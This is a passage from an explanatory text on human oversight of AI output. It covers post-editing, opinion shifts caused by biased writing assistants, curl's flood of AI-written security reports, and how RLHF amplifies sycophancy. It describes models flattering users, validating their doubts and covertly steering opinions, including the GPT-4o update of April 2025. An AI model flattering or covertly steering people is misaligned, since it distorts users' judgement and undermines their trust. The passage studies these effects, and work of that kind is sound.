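Translators distinguish two levels of post-editing. In light post-editing, the editor corrects only what is wrong or hard to understand and leaves clumsy sentences alone. In full post-editing, she tries to make the text as good as one a person translated from scratch. Light post-editing is enough for an internal memo that someone will read once, but a contract needs full post-editing.

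There are three common ways to measure the effort. Time includes the reading and thinking, but also any interruptions. Keystrokes include changes that the editor makes and then undoes. The share of words changed compares only the draft with the final version. The standard form of this last measure is HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate:

HTER = smallest number of edits that turn the draft into the final version / words in the final version.

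An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a phrase. If a translator replaces two words and deletes one, and the final sentence has 30 words, its HTER is 10 percent.

Editors with different knowledge treat the same draft differently. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had people correct French machine translations of English research abstracts about natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Sixteen of the editors were researchers in the field, many correcting translations of their own abstracts, and the other four came from translation and linguistics. Both groups had to produce French fit for a journal, which amounts to full post-editing.

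For the 24 texts that both groups edited, the researchers' versions were about 12 percent longer than the machine's, and the translators' were about 1 percent longer. The groups also differed significantly in terminology and fluency, and Minder and colleagues stress the importance of knowing the subject. A translator may not know which of two plausible French terms the field uses, but the abstract's author does. An author can also add things she wishes she had said the first time, which may explain some of the extra length. There were only four translators, so one careless editor could have changed the result. The drafts came from three dedicated translation systems, so the study provides little evidence about how much correction the latest general-purpose models need.

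Agencies often pay less per word for post-editing than for translation from scratch. At 60 percent of the usual rate, a translator has to work 1.67 times as fast to earn the same per hour. Whether she can depends on the quality of the draft, which she may not know when she accepts the job.

Even careful post-editing leaves traces of the machine's wording. An editor whose job is to correct errors has little reason to change an acceptable sentence, even if she might have written it differently. These traces hardly matter in a technical manual, but they matter more in a text meant to express what its author thinks.

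### How a draft steers its editor

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the US to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested text whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word. The researchers had secretly instructed the model behind it, GPT-3, to argue that social media is good for society when helping one group and bad when helping the other.

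A separate group of 500 judges then classified the sentences. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Haste explains part of this, because those who finished quickly shifted the most towards their assistant's view, but people who spent four to six minutes also shifted.

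Participants' own opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The effect was small (0.22 standard deviations), and the critical assistant had an effect of about the same size in the other direction (0.19). Few people noticed the bias. Even among those whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30 percent said its suggestions were not balanced.

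Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later tested whether a warning would help, which Jakesch and colleagues had not done, in a study with 2,582 people (Dolan, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 2026). In their first experiment, an assistant that favoured standardized tests moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted none of the suggested text.

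Weeks before the writing task in the second experiment, the researchers measured participants' opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. People who wrote with a biased assistant moved toward its position, while the control group didn't move. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

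The two studies' agreement is reassuring, but their teams overlap. Both used assistants that the researchers had deliberately made one-sided, so they don't show how ordinary assistants affect opinions. Neither study shows whether the new opinions last.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) suggests how the influence works, based on interviews with 19 people who had just written with a similar assistant. The interviewers played back a recording of each session as they talked. When the assistant offered a point, people tended to stop working out their own next one and consider whether they agreed with the suggestion. They often accepted points they didn't object to, even ones they would never have raised, and then reworded them to sound like themselves. "It's the same ideas, but just written differently," one participant said. Some who disagreed wrote a rebuttal, so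 their topic still came from the assistant.

The participants felt in control because they could change anything on the screen, but they couldn't choose which points the assistant showed them. The complaints clerk is in a similar position when a draft begins with the 45-day refund limit. She is likely to check whether 45 days have passed, although she should first ask whether the goods arrived broken.

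Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. On average, people with an assistant took 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, since they spent part of the saved time reading and judging suggestions. Translation is a different task, but a client who set an editor's pay by how much of the machine's text she kept could similarly overestimate the time she saved.

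These writers saw a phrase or two at a time. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports on people editing whole paragraphs, which is closer to the clerk's job. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each wrote paragraphs giving their opinion on three political proposals. For each proposal, an AI model also wrote a paragraph based on what they had told it, and they had to edit this paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They changed the AI's paragraph in only 23 percent of cases, and usually only slightly. In 63 percent of cases they preferred it to their own.

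Readers who didn't know about the AI then rated both versions. The AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. They also made the writers seem more alike. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make their views look more extreme, yet they approved text that did. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about such effects did not reliably change how often people edited.

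One remedy for automation bias is to decide on one's own answer first, and these writers had in effect done that. Most still changed nothing, even though they had their own paragraph to compare. They may have been satisfied, since about half of those who preferred the AI's paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. They also had nothing at stake, and someone about to publish under her own name might edit more.

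Changing the system worked better than warning the writers. An instruction to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. When the researchers had the system produce several paragraphs and pick the one it predicted would distort the writer's position least, the exaggeration fell by about 55 percent. But writers then preferred the AI's version only 49 percent of the time, down from 59 percent, probably because the selected paragraphs also made them look less confident and less clear.

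### Asking for comments instead of a draft

The clerk could also write the letter herself and ask the machine to criticize it. Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, compared the two arrangements in advertising. Experts and nonexperts wrote ads without help, with a language model as a "ghostwriter" that did most of the drafting, or with one as a "sounding board" that gave feedback on what they had written. The researchers ran the ads on social media and counted the clicks. The results depended on who was writing:

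- Nonexperts wrote better ads when the model commented on their work. Its drafts gave them no significant benefit.
- Experts wrote worse ads when they started from the model's drafts.

*Large Language Model in Creative Work* analyzes the texts and attributes the damage to anchoring, or staying too close to a starting point. Anchoring can hurt experts more because they might have started somewhere better. Comments, by contrast, brought the content of nonexperts' ads closer to that of experts' ads.

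Clicks measure how real readers respond, which few studies of writing have measured. But an inaccurate ad can still attract clicks, while a complaint letter has to be right. The models were also early. Today's models write better drafts, so experts may lose less by starting from a machine draft, although they may also find a better draft harder to depart from.

The newer study of opinion writing partly supports writing first. Across 20 ratings, Röttger and colleagues found an average distortion of 10.5 points when the AI was given only how strongly the writer agreed with a proposal, and 10.2 when it was given the writer's bullet points. The distortion roughly halved when the AI reworked the writer's full paragraph, to 6.0 points when told to "improve" the text and 4.8 when told to "rewrite" it. The AI still wrote the final text in all these cases, whereas comments would have left the wording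 to the writer.

Machine comments can also steer people by directing their attention to whatever the comments cover. In the code-review experiment described earlier, the comments led reviewers to find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones.

Time limits how often an office can do this. Writing all 1,000 letters herself would take the clerk 250 hours a week. For the 20 most delicate complaints, writing first would take five hours, plus the time to read the comments, compared with two hours to check drafts. That seems a reasonable use of her time, particularly if she is new and so resembles the nonexperts in the advertising study.

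### One letter in three passes

For the remaining letters the clerk has to edit drafts, and the order in which she checks things can reduce their pull. Suppose a customer, Ms Barlow, writes on 18 June that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid. She phoned on 3 May and someone promised her a new lid, which never came. She wants her money back and asks whether she has to return the kettle. The system drafts this reply:

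> Dear Ms Barlow,
>
> Thank you so much for reaching out. We are truly sorry to hear about your kettle. As it reached you on 12 April, your order is unfortunately outside our 45-day refund period. As a gesture of goodwill, we would be delighted to send you a replacement, which will arrive by Friday. We truly value your loyalty.

The clerk goes through it three times.

| Pass | What she compares | What she finds | What she changes |
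|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts and promises | Every date, sum, rule and commitment in the draft against the order record, the refund policy and the stock list | The delivery date is right. The 45-day limit doesn't apply to goods that arrive broken. The kettle is out of stock until July. | Replaces the refusal and the impossible promise with a refund of the $64 that Ms Barlow paid |
| 2. What is missing | Every point in the complaint against the draft | The draft ignores the broken promise about the lid and the question about returning the kettle. It gives no date for a refund. | Adds an apology for the lid, a date, and permission to keep the kettle, after checking the phone log and the returns policy |
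| 3. Wording | The draft against the way the firm wants to sound | Gushing thanks, "truly" twice, "goodwill" for something the firm owes | Cuts them |

The letter she sends is shorter:

> Dear Ms Barlow,
>
> We are sorry that your kettle arrived with a cracked lid, and that the new lid we promised on 3 May never came. We will refund your $64 by 25 June. You can keep the kettle.

The clerk starts the second pass with the complaint because omissions don't show in the draft. If she only rereads the reply, nothing in it will remind her of the phone call.

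The first pass requires her to open the records, which people may not do unprompted. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students described their work with AI. The students reported stepping in 172 times. In 74.4 percent of these cases the output didn't suit the task, for example by being too generic or incomplete, and in 16.9 percent they saw an error. They brought in outside documents or other evidence only eight times. The course was about design, where there is often no record to consult, and the journals can't reveal errors that the students missed. Still, checking only whether the draft seemed suitable would not have exposed the promise to deliver by Friday.

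If the clerk starts with the wording, she will probably work on the sentence about goodwill. She might make it warmer and shorter, which would make the wrongful refusal before it read more smoothly. Polished prose can also make a draft seem well informed. One writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues began to believe the assistant because its vocabulary sounded like that of someone who had researched the subject. And after several minutes of improving sentences, the clerk may feel that she has checked the letter, although she hasn't compared any of it with the records. This case for checking the facts first rests on reasoning, not on a direct test. An office could test it by giving clerks the same flawed drafts and randomly assigning them to start with the facts or the wording.

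### What the share of changed words can show

The clerk replaced nearly everything in Ms Barlow's letter. If that happens often, the clerk might as well write such letters from scratch, and someone should look at the instructions. A low share of changed words is harder to interpret. The writers who left 77 percent of the AI's paragraphs untouched may have found them accurate, or may not have read them closely.

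The measure also has to account for how severe each error is. Minder and colleagues give 0 points for a neutral error, 1 for a minor one, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, which makes the content completely false or unusable. Suppose the office counts a wrong refund amount as critical and checks four 100-word letters.

| What happened | Share of words changed | Error points in the draft | Error points in the letter sent |
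|---|---|---|---|
| The draft was right, and the clerk checked it | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| The sum was wrong, and the clerk missed it | 0% | 25 | 25 |
| The clerk corrected the wrong sum | 1% | 25 | 0 |
| The clerk rewrote half the letter but missed the wrong sum | 50% | 25 | 25 |

A one-word edit helped the customer most, and the most extensive edit didn't help at all. Edits can also do harm. Minder and colleagues describe a scheme for grading post-editors that distinguishes between good corrections, unnecessary changes and changes that introduce an error, which HTER doesn't capture.

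Paying or judging people by the share of words they change would therefore be a mistake. It would reward a clerk who rewrote half a letter but not one who confirmed that a draft was right, which may take just as long. The same caution applies when a vendor uses edits to train its system or when someone offers them as proof of authorship in a copyright dispute.

For a better measure, a second person scores a random sample of letters before and after editing, checking them against the records. If the drafts contain 200 error points and the edited letters contain 80, the clerk has removed 60 percent of the weighted errors. The office can then see whether she is correcting the serious mistakes or mainly punctuation.

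## Choosing among machine outputs

Instead of correcting a single draft, the clerk can ask the system for several and send the best one. She can choose by whatever standard she likes, but she doesn't decide what is on offer. If none of four drafts to Ms Barlow mentions the lid that the firm promised her, no choice among them will put it in. (Whether selecting and arranging outputs makes a person their author is a question for copyright law, which comes up later.)

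### What the best of several is worth

Suppose the quality of the drafts follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The best of four drafts is then, on average, 1.03 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of 16 is 1.77 better. To gain that much, the clerk has to recognize the best draft. If her impression of a draft is only partly related to its true quality, the draft that impresses her most is often partly good and partly lucky. Her average gain is

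gain = r × m(n),

where m(n) is the figure for the best of *n* drafts and r is the correlation between her impression and the true quality.

| Drafts to choose from | Gain if she judges perfectly | Gain if r = 0.5 | Time at six minutes a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 24 minutes |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 48 minutes |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 96 minutes |

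The clerk takes 24 minutes to compare four drafts against the order record, but she can write a letter herself in 15. Choosing from many versions makes more sense for things people can judge at a glance, such as a picture or a headline. A clerk with better judgement also needs fewer drafts. If her ratings have a correlation of 0.86 with the drafts' actual quality, she does as well with four drafts as a clerk with a correlation of 0.5 does with 16.

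The gain also depends on how much the drafts differ and what the clerk judges them by. If half of the variance in quality comes from something all drafts of a letter share, such as the instructions, even a perfect judge gains only 0.73 standard deviations by choosing from four drafts. If 2 percent of drafts contain a serious error unrelated to tone and the clerk chooses by tone, 2 percent of the letters she picks will contain one too, however many drafts she reads.

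### When the outputs arrive uninvited

The clerk can decide how many drafts to ask for, but the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, can't decide how many security reports they receive. Anyone who thinks they have found a security flaw in curl can send a report, and a small team decides which reports describe real flaws. AI made the reports easy to write, but the team still had to check them.

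Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, described the time his team spent reviewing vulnerability reports in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). The team had seven members, most of whom had other jobs. Three or four of them looked at each report for 30 minutes to three hours each, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work. About a fifth of that year's reports were "AI slop", and only about 5 percent of all reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. At that rate, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for each genuine vulnerability.

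The project has since tried several remedies.

| When (2026) | What the project did | What followed, or what it costs |
|---|---|---|
| End of January | Stopped paying rewards, after more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities | Reports fell off, then came back better and about twice as often as in 2025 |
| July | Accepted no vulnerability reports for a month | Maintainers rested and worked on other things; seven reports came in the first week afterwards |
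| October | Limited each contributor to two open pull requests | Contributors must finish one change before offering many more |
| From 26 October | Moved reports of low and medium severity into public view | Outsiders can help, but attackers also learn of flaws slightly earlier |
| November | Stopped counting many far-fetched flaws as vulnerabilities | More reports count as ordinary bugs |

By April the worthless reports had almost disappeared, and the team was confirming 15 to 16 percent of all reports as vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Ending the rewards may have helped, but it probably wasn't the main cause. Other projects saw the same improvement, and Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes Stenberg as mainly crediting better tools.

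Better reports made more work for the team. The team can close a made-up report once someone has debunked it, but a real vulnerability also needs a patch, a history of when the flaw appeared and a public advisory. In May, when more than one report a day was coming in, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he spent almost all his days on them. His weekly email of 24 October 2026 mentions a stretch of about ten a day, which would take 15 hours of work a day even at 1.5 hours each.

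People often advise the curl project to ignore any report that AI helped to write. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg replies that the reports are now typically correct and that every recent one involved AI to some extent, so ignoring them would leave users exposed. For example, in September a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's scanner for open-source code, reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. Under rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

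The same scanner's output still needs a lot of sorting. In November it sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The team confirmed 11 percent of the reports as vulnerabilities, compared with 15 to 16 percent in the spring, but it had raised its standard in the meantime. Because an acceptance rate depends on both the chooser's standard and the quality of the reports, the two figures can't show whether the reports got worse.

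The backlog that the team feared from the July pause did not arrive. In his email of 8 August 2026, Stenberg counted one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity, among the first week's seven reports. But he conceded in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that nobody yet knew whether attackers had used the pause. Handling reports in public doesn't reduce the work, as he says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), though it may spread it among more people. A more direct remedy is to ask the sender for a script that triggers the flaw, a proposed patch and a short explanation in the sender's own words. Like asking developers to review their own changes, this moves part of the checking to the person who can do it most easily.

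### What the system left out

Curl's team sees every report that anyone sends, but a person who asks an AI system to search for information sees only what it returns, not what it rejected. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region about this kind of work. One journalist's AI tool couldn't find Arabic sources on a Middle Eastern foundation. When she asked about a subject she had covered before, it returned only her own articles.

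The researchers then asked three systems with web access how long a German plant's groundwater permit ran and how much water it allowed the plant to extract each year. A public investigation by the news organization CORRECTIV contained the answer. Two systems couldn't find the figures, and the third gave 2040 and 450,000 cubic meters. When the researchers supplied the link, all three correctly answered 2042 and 1.3 million.

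A journalist could have caught the wrong figures by checking them. But if she had asked a broad question about water use in the region and received an accurate answer that left out the investigation, she could have verified every sentence without learning that the investigation existed. In the interviews, people mostly treated such gaps as accuracy problems to solve with better prompts or models. Better prompts can help, but only if the user already suspects that something is missing.

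Omissions also occur when a system rewrites a text that a person has already approved. Yu, Chi and colleagues had four models adapt 12 news articles for five kinds of reader. The versions kept each article's main idea but only about 75 percent of the information the researchers considered essential to understanding it. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised that share by about five percentage points. An editor can find these omissions by comparing a version with the original, but can't check a thousand versions this way.

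The search tests covered only four questions, so they show how a source can drop out but not how often. The researchers also didn't compare the systems with an ordinary search engine, which hides many sources on its later pages. An editor could roughly test a system by asking about a subject she knows well. If she can name ten good sources and the system returns six of them, she should expect it to miss many on subjects she knows less well.

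### Better works and a narrower pool

People choosing separately among machine outputs can end up with similar results, even when every output is good. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, ran an online experiment in which some writers of short stories could get ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But these stories were more similar to each other than those that people wrote alone.

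Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the model but readers as a group get a narrower range of stories. A writer choosing an idea can't notice the narrowing because she doesn't see what the others chose, though a magazine editor might. If the editor has room for ten stories and six of the best submissions share a twist, she would give up some average quality for variety.

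Artists who adopted image generators show a more mixed pattern. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art*, studied more than four million works by over 50,000 users of an online art platform. Adopters produced about 25 percent more work, and viewers became about 50 percent more likely per view to mark it as a favourite. Over time, the subjects of their most original works became more novel, but their subjects became less novel on average. Visual style became less novel both on average and in the most original works. Because the artists chose whether to adopt the tools, cause and effect are harder to separate than in the story experiment. If the pattern is right, curators have more original work to find but must search through more ordinary work to find it.

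Recent papers repeat the warning about sameness more often than they test it on new models. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* (2026) cites research in which AI help produced more ideas without more variety, and suggests that models favour the most probable wording. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind* (2026) still relies on the story experiment to argue for considering single works and the collective pool separately. The newer opinion-writing study by Röttger and colleagues also found that AI made writers seem more alike. None of this shows whether the latest models would narrow a pool of stories as much as the 2024 model did.

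How much it matters that outputs are alike depends on the work. A complaints office has good reason to want them alike, because two customers with the same complaint should get the same answer.

### What a choice tells the machine

When a vendor records which draft the clerk picked, her choice becomes a preference signal, but it carries little information. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Picking one of 16 drafts conveys at most log₂ 16, or 4 bits, and less if some drafts were more likely to be picked from the start.

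Approvals convey much less because they are so predictable. If someone approves a share *p* of requests, each decision conveys at most

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits on average. At the 97 percent approval rate of Claude Code users, H is 0.19. A refusal carries about 5 bits and an approval only 0.04, so most of the information comes from the few refusals.

At this rate a week of decisions on 1,000 letters conveys at most 194 bits. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so the clerk could convey as much by typing a sentence or two. She could also say what was wrong. If she picks the seventh draft, the system can't tell whether she liked its tone or its refund date. (Ratings that compare two outputs, the subject of the next section, convey at most one bit each.)

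These limits apply to how much information a choice carries, not to how important it is. Refusing to let an agent delete the customer database takes a single click, and it may be the most valuable thing an overseer does all year. A clerk who picks at random among 16 drafts uses all four bits that the choice can carry, but gives the system no information about quality.

### Training on what people picked

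Small signals add up if a developer trains the next model on the outputs that people chose. Ferbach and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this leads. In their model a system produces several outputs, and a person picks output *x* with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is a reward that stands for how much people like it. The developer trains the next version on the picks, and the cycle repeats. When people choose from a large number of outputs, each round changes the probability of an output roughly as follows:

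new probability of x ∝ old probability of x × e^r(x).

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward rises from round to round until the model produces only the outputs that people like best. This happens without anyone writing down the preference or training a separate reward model. The final outputs vary only if people like several of them equally well.

Suppose half of the office's drafts are warm and half are brief. The clerk sees two at a time, and when she gets one of each, she picks the warm one two-thirds of the time. If *p* is the share of warm drafts, and the next version produces them in the proportion she picked them, its share is p + p(1 − p)/3. The share rises from 50 to 58 percent after one round, 86 percent after five and 98 percent after ten, so brief drafts almost disappear even though the clerk picks them in a third of the mixed pairs.

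Fresh human data slows this down and can stop it. If people write a tenth of the training letters in every round, half of them warm and half brief, the warm share settles at 86 percent. If people write half of the training letters, it settles at 58 percent. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that a large enough share of real data keeps the model close to the real distribution while it still moves towards what people prefer.

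*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports the same pattern in an experiment with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. As the researchers repeatedly retrained an image model on selected outputs, it produced more and more airplanes, the most preferred class. Mixing in real pictures brought its output back towards the original range.

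The proof assumes that people's taste is fixed and that the model learns its training data perfectly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead lets taste change along with the model. People's tastes can then drift and the variety of outputs can collapse, so the choice of real data matters more. The experiments in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's opinions make such drift plausible, though they lasted minutes rather than many rounds of training.

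The complaints office can supply fresh human data only if people still write some of its letters. The clerk would have to write them before seeing the machine's draft, since a letter she edited would put some of the machine's patterns back into the training data.

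## Giving ratings and preferences that train the system

A developer can retrain a model directly on the drafts that people picked, but many use a second model as well. People compare outputs, the second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It applies people's judgements, including their mistakes, to questions that no rater saw.

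### From a choice to a behaviour

In the complaints office the process would have three steps.

1. The system writes two replies to the same complaint and a rater picks the better one. Raters do this for thousands of pairs.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every reply a number, so that the numbers predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
3. The system writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty for departing from the original model limits how far the system can change in pursuit of a high score.

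The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two replies, then

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The chance that a rater prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give each reply a 50 percent chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward reply a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it a 90 percent chance.

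For the third step, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result about where ideal training would end up:

new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × e^(r/w),

where w is the weight of the penalty. A small w lets the system chase reward more aggressively. Real training only approximates this formula, but it shows what happens to the raters' preferences on the way.

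### When raters disagree

Suppose the raters compare a warm reply, A, with a brief one, B. Sixty percent of them choose A nine times in ten, and the other 40 percent choose it two times in ten. The pooled rate is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

The reward model learns a gap of 0.49 in favour of A, as if everyone mildly preferred warmth, although one group strongly prefers A and the other clearly prefers B. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training would take a system from writing both kinds equally often to writing A 99 percent of the time, and the 40 percent who like brief letters would hardly ever get one.

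Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater was. They prove that when there is hidden context, the usual method ranks outputs by a voting rule called the Borda count, which here means an output's average chance of beating the alternatives. The rule ignores how much is at stake for the people who lose. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns from customers who mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most customers slightly but seriously harms those who need the money.

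Voting rules also give people reasons to vote tactically. A rater who wants the chatbot to mention the grant could vote against the most popular rival answer every time it appears, even when it is paired with a worse one. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters can gain from misreporting their preferences this way, but don't measure how many raters misreport.

As a remedy, they train the reward model to estimate a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people disagree. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method detected the conflict without information about who had judged what. The complaints office could then ask customers which style they prefer instead of averaging their tastes.

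### How a slight bias grows

Raters who agree with each other can still share a bias. If agreeable replies win 55 percent of otherwise equal comparisons, the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. The effect of this gap depends on the penalty weight. The table assumes that half of the original model's replies were agreeable.

| Penalty weight | Agreeable replies after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
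| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |

With a weight of 1, the system reproduces the raters' preference, but with a weight of 0.1 it turns a preference they might not have noticed in themselves into a habit. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect almost disappears when the original model is already confident of its answer. If only 1 percent of its replies were agreeable, the same training would raise the share to 7 percent.

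The words "otherwise equal" matter because a difference in correctness can outweigh the bias. Suppose raters choose a correct reply over a wrong one 70 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.85. If the rewards add up, a wrong but agreeable reply scores 0.65 less than a correct but blunt one, and training nearly eliminates it. The bias does the most damage when raters can't tell which reply is right, because correctness then adds no reward. For example, a rater can't tell whether a refund letter is right without seeing the order record.

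Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. In the example, the penalty would be 0.20. To apply it, a developer needs a way to tell when a reply endorses a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues also report that reward gaps of this kind were common in their experiments and shifted the system's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

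### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account.

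OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This is an early assessment, made without a test that separates the effects of the changes.

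A hypothetical example shows how such a shift could happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 below a candid one on the main signal but 0.2 above it on the thumbs signal. With the main signal alone and a penalty weight of 0.1, training turns an even split into 5 percent flattering replies. Adding the thumbs signal at equal weight raises that share to 27 percent. If the developer counts the thumbs signal double, the flattering reply's combined score is 0.1 higher than the candid one's, and its share rises to 73 percent with no change in users' ratings.

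Before the launch, the new version generally did well in OpenAI's standard behaviour tests and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter people, and the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and launched the model.

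The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI judges them by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users rate flattering answers more highly, a model trained partly on their ratings will look better in a test that counts those ratings. The testers' discomfort was evidence that depended less on these measures.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before release, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and to let some users try new versions early. Both accounts were published too early to include evidence of whether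 these measures worked.

### What users prefer

Experiments since then suggest that people rate flattery above criticism, but they don't clearly rate it above the ordinary behaviour of current models.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In one of their experiments, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either flattering or not. Afterwards, those who had talked to the flattering chatbot were about 25 percent more convinced that they were in the right and about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and thought its answers were better. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated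 the quality of the flattering answers 9 percent higher.

People may prefer a flattering chatbot for reasons other than the quality of its advice. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose which one to continue with. The flattering one got 54.6 percent of the choices. The people who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

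Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared GPT-5.4-mini's ordinary behaviour with its behaviour under three different sets of instructions. They had 398 people discuss policy with the model or get its comments on their emails. In a separate test of whether the model kept to correct answers when a user pushed back, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary version and 8.7 percent for the most flattering one. But people found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. The two flattering versions earned no better ratings than the ordinary one, though with about 50 people per version in each study, the comparison could have missed a small difference.

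A larger experiment supports this. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants found a chatbot with extra flattery less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter about as much as users like. If so, ratings won't push models to flatter more and more, but developers who make a model more candid will get lower ratings.

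Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who talked to an ordinary chatbot ended up further from their initial leaning than people who decided alone, even though the chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for that leaning than against it. The chatbot users also did slightly better on tasks with a right answer. These results seem to conflict with the finding that flattery distorts judgement, but Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering adviser with a candid one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no adviser. A flattering adviser can be better than none and still worse than a candid one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, too, extra flattery weakened the chatbot's effect.

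### Good ratings for harmful conversations

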